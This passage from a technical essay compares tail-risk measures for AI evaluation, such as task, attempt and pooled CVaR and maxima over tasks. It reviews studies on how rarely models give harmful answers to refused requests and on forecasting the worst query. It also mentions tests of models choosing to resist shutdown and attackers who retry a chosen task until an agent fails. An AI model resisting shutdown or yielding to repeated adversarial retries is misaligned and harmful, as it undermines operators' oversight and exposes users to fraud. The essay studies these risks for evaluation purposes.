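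Attempt CVaR depends on how failures are spread across tasks, but for pass/fail outcomes it is close to a score that evaluators already have. On one task it equals min(1, (1 − p)/q), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the fraction of attempts counted as the worst cases. Any task that the system fails at least a fraction q of the time therefore counts as a complete failure. If q = 1/k, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts, 1 − p^k, is between 63% and 100% of the CVaR, and the same bounds hold after averaging over tasks. Reporting pass^10 therefore already provides most of the information that attempt CVaR at 10% would add.

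For a pass/fail benchmark, task CVaR is the useful addition because it gives the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which neither the success rate nor pass^k gives directly. The loss on each attempt is 0 or 1, but the average loss on a task, 1 − p, can also fall anywhere in between.

### Which of the four is larger

Pooled CVaR is always at least as large as task CVaR and attempt CVaR, because all three average over a fraction q of the attempts, and pooled CVaR uses the worst attempts regardless of task. Task CVaR includes whole tasks, even their good attempts, and attempt CVaR includes the same fraction of attempts from every task, even tasks that went well.

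Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns this into a short proof. Write m for the average loss on the drawn task. The graph of max(x − t, 0) never bends downward, so Jensen's inequality applies again: the average of max(L − t, 0) over the attempts at a task is at least max(m − t, 0). Averaging over tasks gives, for every t:

t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q ≥ t + E[max(m − t, 0)]/q ≥ task CVaR

The last step holds because task CVaR is the minimum of the middle expression. When t minimises the left side, that side equals the pooled CVaR.

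For attempt CVaR, the same formula shows that t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q, computed for any one task and any t, is at least the CVaR of the attempts at that task. Averaging over tasks with the same t shows that the expression for all attempts together is at least the attempt CVaR. The minimum of that expression over t is the pooled CVaR, so the pooled CVaR is also at least the attempt CVaR. The pooled value can be higher because pooling uses one cutoff for all tasks, while attempt CVaR allows each task its own.

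Two-level CVaR is also at least as large as task CVaR and attempt CVaR, because at one of the two levels it replaces a plain average with an average of the worst part. But it can be larger or smaller than pooled CVaR. Because it covers only a fraction q² of the attempts, it is often the most pessimistic of the four, but the following case is an exception.

Let q be 0.5 and suppose there are two equally likely tasks. The risky task loses 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The steady task always loses 1.9. The worst half of attempts at the risky task average a loss of 0.1 × 10/0.5 = 2. This is more than the steady task's 1.9, so the risky task is the worst half of the tasks and the two-level CVaR is 2. In the pooled list, losses of 10 make up 5% of all attempts, and losses of 1.9 fill the other 45% of the worst half. The pooled CVaR is (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 1.9)/0.5 = 2.71.

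The two-level figure is lower because four fifths of the worst half of the attempts at the risky task lose nothing. Pooling leaves out those zeros and counts attempts at the steady task instead. Task CVaR is 1.9 here and attempt CVaR is 1.95. The order reverses if the risky task loses 10 half of the time and the steady task loses nothing, which makes the two-level CVaR 10 and the pooled CVaR 5. If a safety case sets a limit on one of these figures, meeting it is therefore little evidence about whether the system would meet the same limit on the other.

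### Pooled tails in published evaluations

The best-known names for these measures rarely indicate which of the four a study has computed. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The study combines the four scores h into H = 1 − ∏(1 − h) and converts H to a loss of −log(1 − H). Its main result for each model is the CVaR for the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45.

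Abhishek and colleagues describe this as a tail over prompts, but they collected only one answer per prompt, so the tail in effect pools prompts and attempts. Differences between prompts explained 25.8% of the variance in the losses, and differences between models explained 13.9%. The remaining 60% combines each model's weaknesses on certain prompts with random variation in the single answer sampled.

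The study reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its results don't support this. Wherever two models' CVaRs differ by a factor of two or more, their averages differ by a factor of at least 2.8. Average loss rises almost fourteenfold from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to the worst, Llama 3.1 405B (0.158 to 2.154), while CVaR rises fivefold (1.689 to 8.397). The eleven models rank in the same order by CVaR as by average loss, except that one neighbouring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swaps places. Two of the three judges, one of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the models tested.

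The tail was more informative about causes. Because the loss is a sum of four parts, Abhishek and colleagues could calculate how much each part contributed to the worst 5%. The largest share was bias for Llama 3.3 70B, at 44%, and factual unreliability for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%, so the developers of the two models would have different problems to work on.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) also uses a pooled tail, but counts one model as beating another outright if its CVaR is at least as good at every q from 0 to 1. Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance, and it implies that any risk-averse person would prefer the first model's results or be indifferent. Because a model can be better at some values of q and worse at others, the study measures how much of the gap between the two models' CVaR curves comes from values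 of q where the first model is worse. It then ranks models by the average of this figure against all rivals.

To measure toxic output, Nitsure and colleagues had five open-weight models complete about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, ten times each. They then pooled each model's roughly 200,000 completions to compare the models. With ten completions per prompt, they could have examined separately, at least roughly, the worst prompts and the worst completions of a given prompt. For the combined set of prompts, the ranking by CVaR curves matched a simpler ranking by quantiles (the VaR at every level), with MosaicML's MPT-30b as the least toxic model and Llama 2 70b as the most toxic when the scoring covered only the generated text.

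Their example of a changed ranking is the language model Flan-T5, which they compared with eleven others on 5,000 instructions. It ranked sixth by average win rate, which counts how often a model's output beats another's, but close to last by CVaR curves. This is good evidence against win rates, which ignore the margin of each win or loss, but weaker evidence for looking at tails, because the ranking by quantiles also put Flan-T5 near the bottom. On a pass/fail benchmark, their method would simply rank systems by success rate, since min(1, f/q) puts any two systems in the same order at every q, apart from ties.

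### The worst runs at a fixed task

Reinforcement learning researchers were using CVaR on repeated runs before anyone applied it to chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards its actions bring. Chan and colleagues at Google proposed reliability measures that apply CVaR to sudden drops in performance during training, to the final results of separate training runs, and to repeated runs of one finished policy. Only the repeated runs of a finished policy are attempts in the sense used here. Separate training runs produce separate systems, so variation in their results is a risk for the developer who trains a model rather than for the user of a particular one.

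Chan and colleagues computed each measure separately for each environment, such as one Atari game. Because rewards in different games have different units, they then ranked the algorithms within each game and averaged the ranks across games. This resembles attempt CVaR, except that it averages ranks instead of losses, so the size of a bad result no longer counts after ranking. In tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses the same measure on repeated runs of a fixed policy.

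Bourigault and colleagues also look at the worst 10% of runs for each task separately. Most runs of a language-model agent never reach the situations that produce the worst results, so an evaluator who just runs the agent many times gets mostly uneventful runs. Their method, Tail-Influence Sampling, is meant to address this problem and works when the evaluator can restart the agent from any point.

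In one experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question and states its confidence. A program then prompts it to reconsider, challenge or verify the answer, depending on that confidence. Each new prompt contains the question and the latest answer and confidence, but no earlier history. There are ten possible answers and nine confidence levels, so only 91 prompts are possible, including the opening one. The evaluator can query the model with each prompt directly, estimate how often each response follows, and use those frequencies to calculate the distribution of final scores.

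Tail-Influence Sampling uses a small pilot sample to measure how strongly random variation in the responses to each prompt affects the estimated CVaR, then divides the remaining queries among the prompts in proportion to that effect. On CliffWalking, a toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, its mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs using the same resources.

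On the multiple-choice questions, the basic method sometimes did worse than spreading queries evenly. With six calls per run, its error was 1.38 times as large for one of six models and 1.77 times as large for another, because a small pilot can miss a rare but severe response. Bourigault and colleagues then averaged the method's query shares with shares based on how often the agent reaches each prompt. This version's error was between 5.6% and 9.3% of the error from an even spread, and for five of the six models it was the lowest of any method they tried. All these tests used stored response frequencies instead of live models, so the estimates could be compared with an exact CVaR.

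For choosing a summary, the more informative comparison is with a version that aimed its queries at the average loss instead of the tail. On questions about financial reports, targeting the tail was clearly worse in 15 of 16 settings and clearly better in none. On multiple-choice questions with a scoring rule that made confident mistakes nearly worthless, it was clearly better in 23 of 24. The financial answers mostly fall under the rule above. When fewer than a tenth of runs go wrong at all, the CVaR at 10% is ten times the average loss, and the average is easier to estimate.

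Some developers use attempt CVaR as a training goal. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method that scores a model's responses with a learned reward, takes the worst fraction of the responses to each prompt, and averages over prompts. The earlier method discourages the occasional harmful response to a prompt that the model usually handles well, but it puts no extra weight on a prompt that always draws a harmful response, because the final average weights all prompts equally. B's hopeless task would count for a tenth of the total, as it does in the plain average.

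### The hardest tasks

Greenberg and colleagues use task CVaR for commercial as well as technical reasons. If a tenth of a company's clients get poor results, others may stay away even when the average is high. They study agents that adapt to new tasks, such as driving in a certain kind of weather and traffic. They aim to maximise the average return over the worst fraction of tasks, where each task's return is an average over attempts. A drive that goes badly by chance on an easy road therefore has little effect on this measure.

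They also prove that the two kinds of tail behave differently in training. A learning algorithm normally subtracts a baseline from each return to reduce noise in its estimate of how to change the policy. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy's actions leaves this estimate unbiased when the goal is the average return, but when the goal is the average of the worst tenth of attempts, only the cutoff for that tenth does. When the policy improves, fewer attempts fall below the old cutoff, so some from above it have to enter the tail to keep it at a tenth. Any other baseline gives these attempts the wrong weight, and the resulting estimate can even point in the opposite direction from the correct one.

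This bias disappears when the tail is the worst tenth of tasks. Improving the policy changes how well the agent does on a task but not how likely the task is to come up. The algorithm finds the tasks with the lowest average returns and learns from every attempt at them, including those that went well. But with q = 0.1 it discards nine tenths of its data, and on several simulated-robot problems this version failed to learn at all. Greenberg and colleagues' improved version draws hard tasks more often from the start, and consistently raised returns on the worst tasks.

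Finding the hard tasks normally requires many attempts at every task. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict which tasks the agent would find hardest after its next update, and trained the agent on those. They compared this with ordinary training and four other methods on five control problems, with ten training runs of each. On a simulated moon landing, the average return on the worst tenth of tasks was 265.8 with the new method and 185.5 with ordinary training. On the worst half of tasks the figures were 285.3 and 243.0, so the gain was larger on the worst tenth. The new method came first on the worst tenth in four of the five problems and second in the other.

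Optimizing for the tail doesn't always improve it, however. An older tail-focused method, for which Wen and colleagues cite Greenberg's work among others, scored only 96.8 on the worst tenth of moon landings. That is far below the score from ordinary training, although the gap is a little under two standard errors. The older method did well on the other problems.

Wen and colleagues also applied their predictor to a language model that learned to solve arithmetic puzzles with pass/fail rewards, but here they no longer singled out the worst cases. They chose puzzles that the model was likely to solve about half the time and reported only average accuracy, which was 55.7% on the harder test set, compared with 51.1% with randomly chosen puzzles. The result therefore doesn't show how the model performs on the puzzles it is least likely to solve.

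### The choice of q

The studies differ in the size of the tail as well as in what it contains:

| Study | Which cases | Summary | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhishek and colleagues | Prompts with one answer each | Pooled CVaR | 5% |
| Nitsure and colleagues | All completions of all prompts | Pooled CVaR | Every level |
| Bourigault and colleagues | Runs at each question | CVaR for each task | 10% |
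| Liu and colleagues | Responses to each prompt | Attempt CVaR | A range |
| Greenberg and colleagues | Tasks | Task CVaR | Set by the user |
| Wen and colleagues | Tasks | Task CVaR | 10% and 50% on control problems |

There is no mathematical reason to prefer 5% or 10% for q. With q = 1, every version of CVaR is the plain average, and as q approaches 0, task CVaR approaches the loss on the single worst task. Liu and colleagues argue that no single level is likely to suit all uses, since medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing. They make q an input to the model, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining it. The user then needs some way to choose q.

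The results can depend heavily on q. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra never solved 147 of the 507 tasks and Kimi-K3 never solved 31. The worst 5% is about 25 tasks, so at that level both models have an observed task CVaR of 100%. At 25%, or about 127 tasks, Astra's is still 100% but Kimi-K3's is at most 96%. Attempt CVaR at 5% gives the opposite order, at 54% for Astra and 87% for Kimi-K3, because a single failure in twenty attempts is enough to count a task as lost. (With so few attempts per task, all these estimates carry some bias.)

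A q can also be too small for the benchmark. Rupawalla uses 25 banking tasks, so the worst 5% is one task and a quarter of another, and CVaR at that level depends mostly on a single task. Even with 901 prompts, Abhishek and colleagues' study has only 45 in the worst 5%. Their ranking changed little when they moved the level to 10% or 2.5%, which is reassuring, though the ranking stays so close to the order of the averages that a large change was unlikely.

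Where there is space, plotting CVaR against q is better than reporting it at a single level. For the 90% versions of A and B, A's task CVaR is 0.1 at every q, while B's is 1 up to q = 0.1 and then falls as 0.1/q until it reaches 0.1 at q = 1. In a plot of attempt CVaR, the two curves are swapped. A reader with both plots could tell the systems apart without trusting anyone's choice of q. An evaluator who must choose one q should base it on the decision at hand. A company that has enough staff to handle a tenth of its requests might choose 10% for the tail over tasks, because it could take those tasks away from the agent.

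### What the losses measure

A tail over attempts, pooled or not, adds little to the success rate and pass^k unless losses vary in size. The tail must also be narrow enough to leave out some failures, so that the CVaR can distinguish a system with many small errors from one with a few large ones. In the financial questions, scores fell gradually with the size of the numerical error, but too few runs went wrong for a 10% tail to differ from the average.

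Graded losses create a separate problem because CVaR is an average, so its value depends on the scale. Abhishek and colleagues reported CVaRs for both H, which can't exceed 1, and −log(1 − H). On the logarithmic scale, a rise in H from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as much as a rise from 0.99 to 0.999. Changing the scale doesn't reorder a model's answers, so the worst 5% contains the same answers on both scales. But Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly lower CVaR than Qwen3-235B on the logarithmic scale (3.868 against 3.895) and a slightly higher one on the original scale (0.971 against 0.967).

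The gaps are tiny, and the two models may well be equally risky. But averaging these scores is unjustified in principle, because Abhishek and colleagues say the scores are meaningful only as an ordering. Despite its faults, VaR would be safer with such scores, because any increasing change of scale leaves the same answer at the cutoff and so can't reverse a ranking.

Losses measured in money or hours of repair work avoid this problem, because their averages mean something outside the benchmark. For an agent that issues refunds, the loss could be the amount paid to the wrong people plus the cost of correcting the records. A company could then compare the CVaR with its reserves or with the cost of having a person check each refund. Few benchmarks record such losses, and there is no agreed unit for harms such as biased advice.

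## The maximum over tasks, and when the best or worst task should decide

When q is small enough, task CVaR covers only the single worst task, and the average success probability over a system's best tasks likewise becomes its p on the single best one. That best task can matter a great deal, because a system that always succeeds at one kind of cyberattack is dangerous even if it fails at 99 others. But "best performance" has at least three meanings, and the choice among them can reverse the ranking of two sets of results.

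### Three meanings of best performance

One meaning is the maximum over tasks, the highest p in the set. Another is pass@k, which averages over all the tasks. People also use the phrase for the chance that the system succeeds at least once on any task at all when it makes k attempts at each:

chance of any success = 1 − ∏(1 − p)^k

The product runs over all the tasks. The formula assumes that results are independent across tasks and across repeated attempts at the same task.

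Take two sets of 100 tasks on which a system has the same success rate, 1%. In the flat set, p is 0.01 for every task. In the spiked set, p is 1 for one task and 0 for the other 99. With five attempts per task, the results are:

| | Flat set | Spiked set |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest p | 0.01 | 1 |
| pass@5 | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| Chance of any success | 0.993 | 1 |

The flat set has the higher pass@5 because retries help a little on every task, while in the spiked set they change nothing. The highest p is a hundred times higher in the spiked set. The chance of at least one success is nearly the same in both sets, because the flat set's 500 attempts at 1% each almost always include one.

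A report that a system succeeded on at least one task is therefore weak evidence of a dependable skill. The evaluator can learn much more by running the successful task again. Five more attempts would all succeed in the spiked set, but would have a 95% chance of all failing in the flat set.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines two of these quantities for harmful outputs. An attempt "succeeds" when the model produces something its developer wants to prevent, so an attacker's best task is the developer's worst query. Worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once, which is the formula above with k = 1. The paper found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high p, as in the flat set.

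### What the maximum leaves out

The average p over the best fraction q of tasks is a CVaR for the upper tail. In the spiked set it is 0.1 for the best tenth of tasks, 0.5 for the best 2% and 1 for the best 1%. Once q is no larger than the weight of the best task, that task fills the whole tail, so the CVaR equals the maximum. If there are infinitely many possible tasks and no single task has positive weight, the CVaR approaches the smallest number that p exceeds with probability zero as q shrinks toward 0.

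The maximum therefore doesn't depend on how often a task comes up, as long as the task's weight isn't zero. If the one solvable task in the spiked set made up a millionth of all requests, the success rate would fall to one in a million, but the maximum would still be 1.

Adding tasks to a benchmark can lower the success rate, but it can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. A system tested on 1,000 tasks therefore has an advantage by this measure over an equally good one tested on 100. Splitting tasks has a similar effect. If an evaluator treats several wordings of a problem as one task, its p is the average over the wordings. If each wording counts as a separate task, at least one of them has a p as high as that average. Adding or splitting tasks can likewise lower the lowest p but can't raise it. With few attempts per task, the highest observed rate tends to overstate the true maximum.

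### What it takes to say that a system cannot do something

A claim that a system can't do any task of some kind is a claim about the maximum. It means that p is below some harmless level on every task of that kind, including the tasks that nobody tested. A low success rate is weak evidence for this claim. On 100 equally weighted tasks, a system with a success rate of 1% could always succeed on one task and always fail on the rest. The success rate alone would rule out a p above 1% on any of these tasks only if it were 0.01% or lower.

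What counts as harmless depends on how many attempts someone can make. With p = 0.001, a person who can afford 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of success. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this with 313 harmful requests, such as a request for help with a deceptive email, and five small open-weight models trained to refuse them. They used no tricks to get around the refusals. They compared one answer per request, built from the model's most likely next piece of text at every step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers:

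| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and with this many answers even a very good judge can raise false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful answer through these errors alone. Olmo's result suggests that the judge's error rate is lower. If its errors fell evenly on all requests, it could have wrongly flagged at most about one harmless Olmo answer in 50,000. Errors at that rate would explain only a small part of the results for the two larger Llama and Qwen models.

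Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a claim about one wording of a task doesn't carry over to another.

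Untested tasks are harder to deal with. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that is likely to give in to a forbidden request on only one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

A claim that a system cannot do a kind of task is more credible when it rests on a step that every such task requires. If the system almost never manages that step, it can't succeed more often on a whole task that includes it, unless the task makes the step easier. Without such a step, the evaluator needs another reason to believe that the untested tasks are no easier than the tested ones. Testing can support a much narrower claim, limited to listed tasks, stated tools and a stated number of attempts.

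### Average value, the worst case and caution in between

Whether the best or worst task should decide a choice depends on what the decision maker knows. Under expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, a decision maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the decision maker knows how often each task will come up and every success is worth the same, the success rate is enough. Expected utility can still give a rare disaster great weight, since a loss of a million with probability 0.001 counts as much as a certain loss of a thousand.

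In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule for people who don't know the probabilities. It chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a milder version, which calculates each option's expected utility under every probability distribution in a set and judges the option by the lowest. Task CVaR fits this pattern because it is the highest expected loss under any task distribution that gives no task more than 1/q times its original weight.

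In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji offer a rule between expected utility and maximin. They start from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Suppose event A has a probability of 1/3, and events B and C share the other 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on A than on B, but would also rather bet on "B or C" than on "A or C". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, because the first requires A to be more likely than B and the second requires the opposite. In both cases, people prefer the bet with known odds.

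The smooth model values an option as follows:

V = E_μ[φ(E_π[u])]

Here π is one possible probability distribution over outcomes, and u is the utility of an outcome. The inner average is the expected utility if π is correct. The function φ transforms that expected utility, and the outer average weights each result by μ, the decision maker's confidence in that π. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the rule penalises options whose expected utility varies from one π to another.

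The original systems A and B both have a success rate of 50%. Suppose an operator has one kind of job and thinks it is equally likely to resemble the half of the tasks that B always solves or the half that B never solves. A's expected utility is 0.5 in either case, while B's is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α as the case in which the degree of caution, α, stays constant. When α is 1, B is worth as much to the operator as a system that succeeds 38% of the time on every task. B's equivalent rate falls to 14% at α = 5 and 3% at α = 20, while A's is 50% for every α. As α grows without limit, B's equivalent rate approaches zero, which is its success rate in the worse possibility, and the rule becomes maximin over the two possibilities.

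Ordinary risk aversion, expressed through u, can't distinguish A from B, because one attempt has only two outcomes and both systems have the same overall chance of success. The smooth model can distinguish them because it averages the attempts within each possibility before applying any caution. A tail over tasks applies the two steps in the same order.

The smooth model gives no reason for such caution when the mix of tasks is known. If the operator will receive jobs from both halves in equal numbers, the two possibilities become one known lottery, and the model treats A and B alike. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) provides a foundation for the special case in which the decision maker believes that data would reveal the true distribution. The operator's problem is close to this, since enough attempts at his job would show which half it resembles. A trial run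 may therefore help him more than choosing α carefully.

Klibanoff and colleagues object that the 1989 rule mixes what a person believes with how cautious he is. If he considers a wider set of distributions, he may have less information or be more cautious, and the rule doesn't separate the two. The smooth model represents belief with μ and caution with φ. It requires more inputs, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental study, describes it as difficult to test without assuming a particular form for φ.

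### Who picks the task, and who may retry

An evaluator can choose a summary more easily after settling who picks the task and who may retry it. The table gives the figure that matters in each case, assuming attempts are independent.

| | One attempt | Someone retries until a success | All k attempts must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks arrive in a known mix | Success rate | pass@k | pass^k |
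| The person who wants a success picks the task | Highest p | 1 − (1 − highest p)^k | (highest p)^k |
| An opponent picks the task | Lowest p | 1 − (1 − lowest p)^k | (lowest p)^k |

The middle row and middle column apply to an attacker who can choose his target and try again. If a system's highest p over the possible targets is 5%, sixty attempts give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, however badly the system does on other targets. If a failed attempt would expose him, the first column applies instead, and his chance is 5%.

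Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refunds, and a fraudster looks for the request that it handles worst. He can repeat that request until the agent pays, so the bottom row and last column apply. An agent that handles the request correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of handling it correctly in all of a hundred tries. Ordinary customers don't choose their requests to defeat the agent, so for them the company can use the top row.

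An attacker can pick the best task only if he knows which one it is. Otherwise he can spread his attempts over all the tasks, and his chance of success is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. In the spiked set he would need at most 100 attempts to find the task that always works, and could then keep exploiting it. In the flat set he would probably also find a success, but it would give him no advantage on his next attempt. The chance of at least one success is also the relevant figure when nobody coordinates the attempts and a single success by anyone would be a catastrophe.

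When the operator doesn't know the mix of tasks and no opponent controls it, task CVaR or the smooth model suits the case better than a plain average or the lowest p. Neither the top row nor the bottom row fits this case.

### Objections to deciding by extremes

A fair objection to maximin, which ranks systems by their worst task, is that it lets one unusual task outweigh a thousand ordinary ones. For example, it ranks a system with p = 0.02 on each of 100 tasks above one with p = 0.01 on one task and p = 1 on the other 99, even though the first system is nearly useless. With equal weights on the 100 tasks and the φ above, the smooth model ranks the first system higher only if caution is extreme, with α above about 460. Maximin makes sense here only if an opponent can choose the task, because the second system will then face the one task it almost always fails.

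On a large benchmark, the best and worst task scores may not distinguish between systems. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 both solved some Thinkingbox tasks in all twenty attempts and others in none, so each has an observed maximum of 100% and minimum of zero. The evaluator can then count the tasks near each extreme, as in the earlier comparison of the two models, or use a tail that includes more than one task.

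Evaluators can also influence an extreme by choosing the tasks. A developer who wants a low maximum can test fewer tasks or leave out ones the system is likely to do well on. Fixing the tasks in advance and testing rival systems on the same ones makes the comparison fair. But a task outside the set may still be easier, so the highest true p within a benchmark is only a lower limit on what the system can do. A developer who treats it as an upper limit is making the inability claim discussed above.

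Worst-case reasoning does not forbid everything, because maximin means comparing the worst cases of all the options, and not using a system has a worst case too. A hospital that rejects an imperfect triage system still has to sort its patients, and its overworked staff also make mistakes. The rule is biased against deployment only when the decision maker examines the worst case of deployment and assumes the alternative is safe.

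### Forecasting the highest probability from a small test

A developer who worries about the worst query in deployment can't test billions of queries beforehand. Jones and colleagues estimate how high the highest p will be among n queries from a much smaller evaluation of m queries. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each evaluation query. This can mean sampling many answers, or calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
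2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit. It is −2.6 for a p of one in a million, −2.2 for one in 10,000 and 0.4 for one half.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that score higher, from its rank. The highest of m scores gets a share of 1/(m + 1), the next 2/(m + 1), and so on. Then fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
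4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. The forecast score is −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of scores above a given level falls almost in a straight line at high levels. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this family.

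As an invented example, suppose the highest p among 1,000 queries is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the fitted line passes through both points. The highest is ten times rarer than the tenth highest, and p rises from 10^−6 to 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. On the line, it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten in rarity. The model looked safe in the test, but the forecast for the highest p is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and 1.7%, or about one success in sixty attempts, among 100,000.

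To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the true highest p in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer.

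The straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, and the typical error is much smaller than the mean. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve. Low forecasts are more worrying than high ones because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

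In a smaller test, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest p from the evaluation. When no evaluation query had worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

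The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, with 100,000 different system prompts in place of the queries. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an option on a questionnaire is very different from taking the action.

None of these tests involved a real deployment. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation set and came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but the tests don't cover that many queries or attackers who adapt their queries to what has worked.

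### When the straight line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the forecast's error to noise from the few highest scores, which makes the line too steep on average and the forecast somewhat too high. This fits the finding that only 34% of the forecasts were too low. Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the true tail is heavier than the straight line implies, and too high if it is lighter.

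The forecast can also miss a whole kind of query. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that the model handles much worse, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. Nobody can predict the scores of these queries from the line through the others' scores. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, with p as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

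They argue that a better forecasting formula can't solve this problem if common inputs carry little information about rare ones. Instead they fine-tune the model so that its highest scores lie closer to the line, and block any change that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this reduced the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly to reduce risk. The game is artificial, and the researchers could train on the rare kinds of input because they had built those inputs into the game.

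Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how hard it is to measure the shape of a tail at all. The tail index, ξ, is zero when the tail falls exponentially, as Jones and colleagues assume for their scores. It is positive for a heavier tail and negative for one that has an upper limit. Zhou measured it for the toxicity of answers from four open-weight models, using a protocol whose requirements he set before the main runs, and found three results that a less careful study might have published:

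- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
- The toxicity scores run from 0 to 1 and pile up near 1. This made the tails look very heavy, with an index of 0.9 or more. After a change of scale that removed the upper limit, the index was close to zero for most of the models.
- Two models seemed to have different tail shapes when the tail began at the 97th percentile, but not at any of the four other starting points that Zhou tried.

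He calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index between two models takes at least 1,570 tail observations from each, or about 31,000 prompts per model if the tail is the top 5%. No pair of models passed all his tests, but only one pair was similar enough in average and tail toxicity for a fair comparison. That pair differed by 0.095, just below the protocol's threshold of 0.1, and the protocol would have detected a true difference of 0.1 less than half the time.

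Zhou didn't test Jones's forecasts. The score used in those forecasts has no upper limit, so the pile-up near 1 doesn't affect it in the same way, and fitting a line with the index ξ assumed to be zero takes far less data than estimating ξ. But ten scores are too few to check that assumption, because the standard formula gives an uncertainty in ξ of roughly 0.3 at that sample size. In the invented example, the line gave a forecast of 1.7% for the highest p among 100,000 queries. With the same slope at the edge of the evaluation data, the forecast would be 20% if ξ were 0.3 and 0.3% if ξ were −0.3.

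### Sampling the tail instead of extending a line

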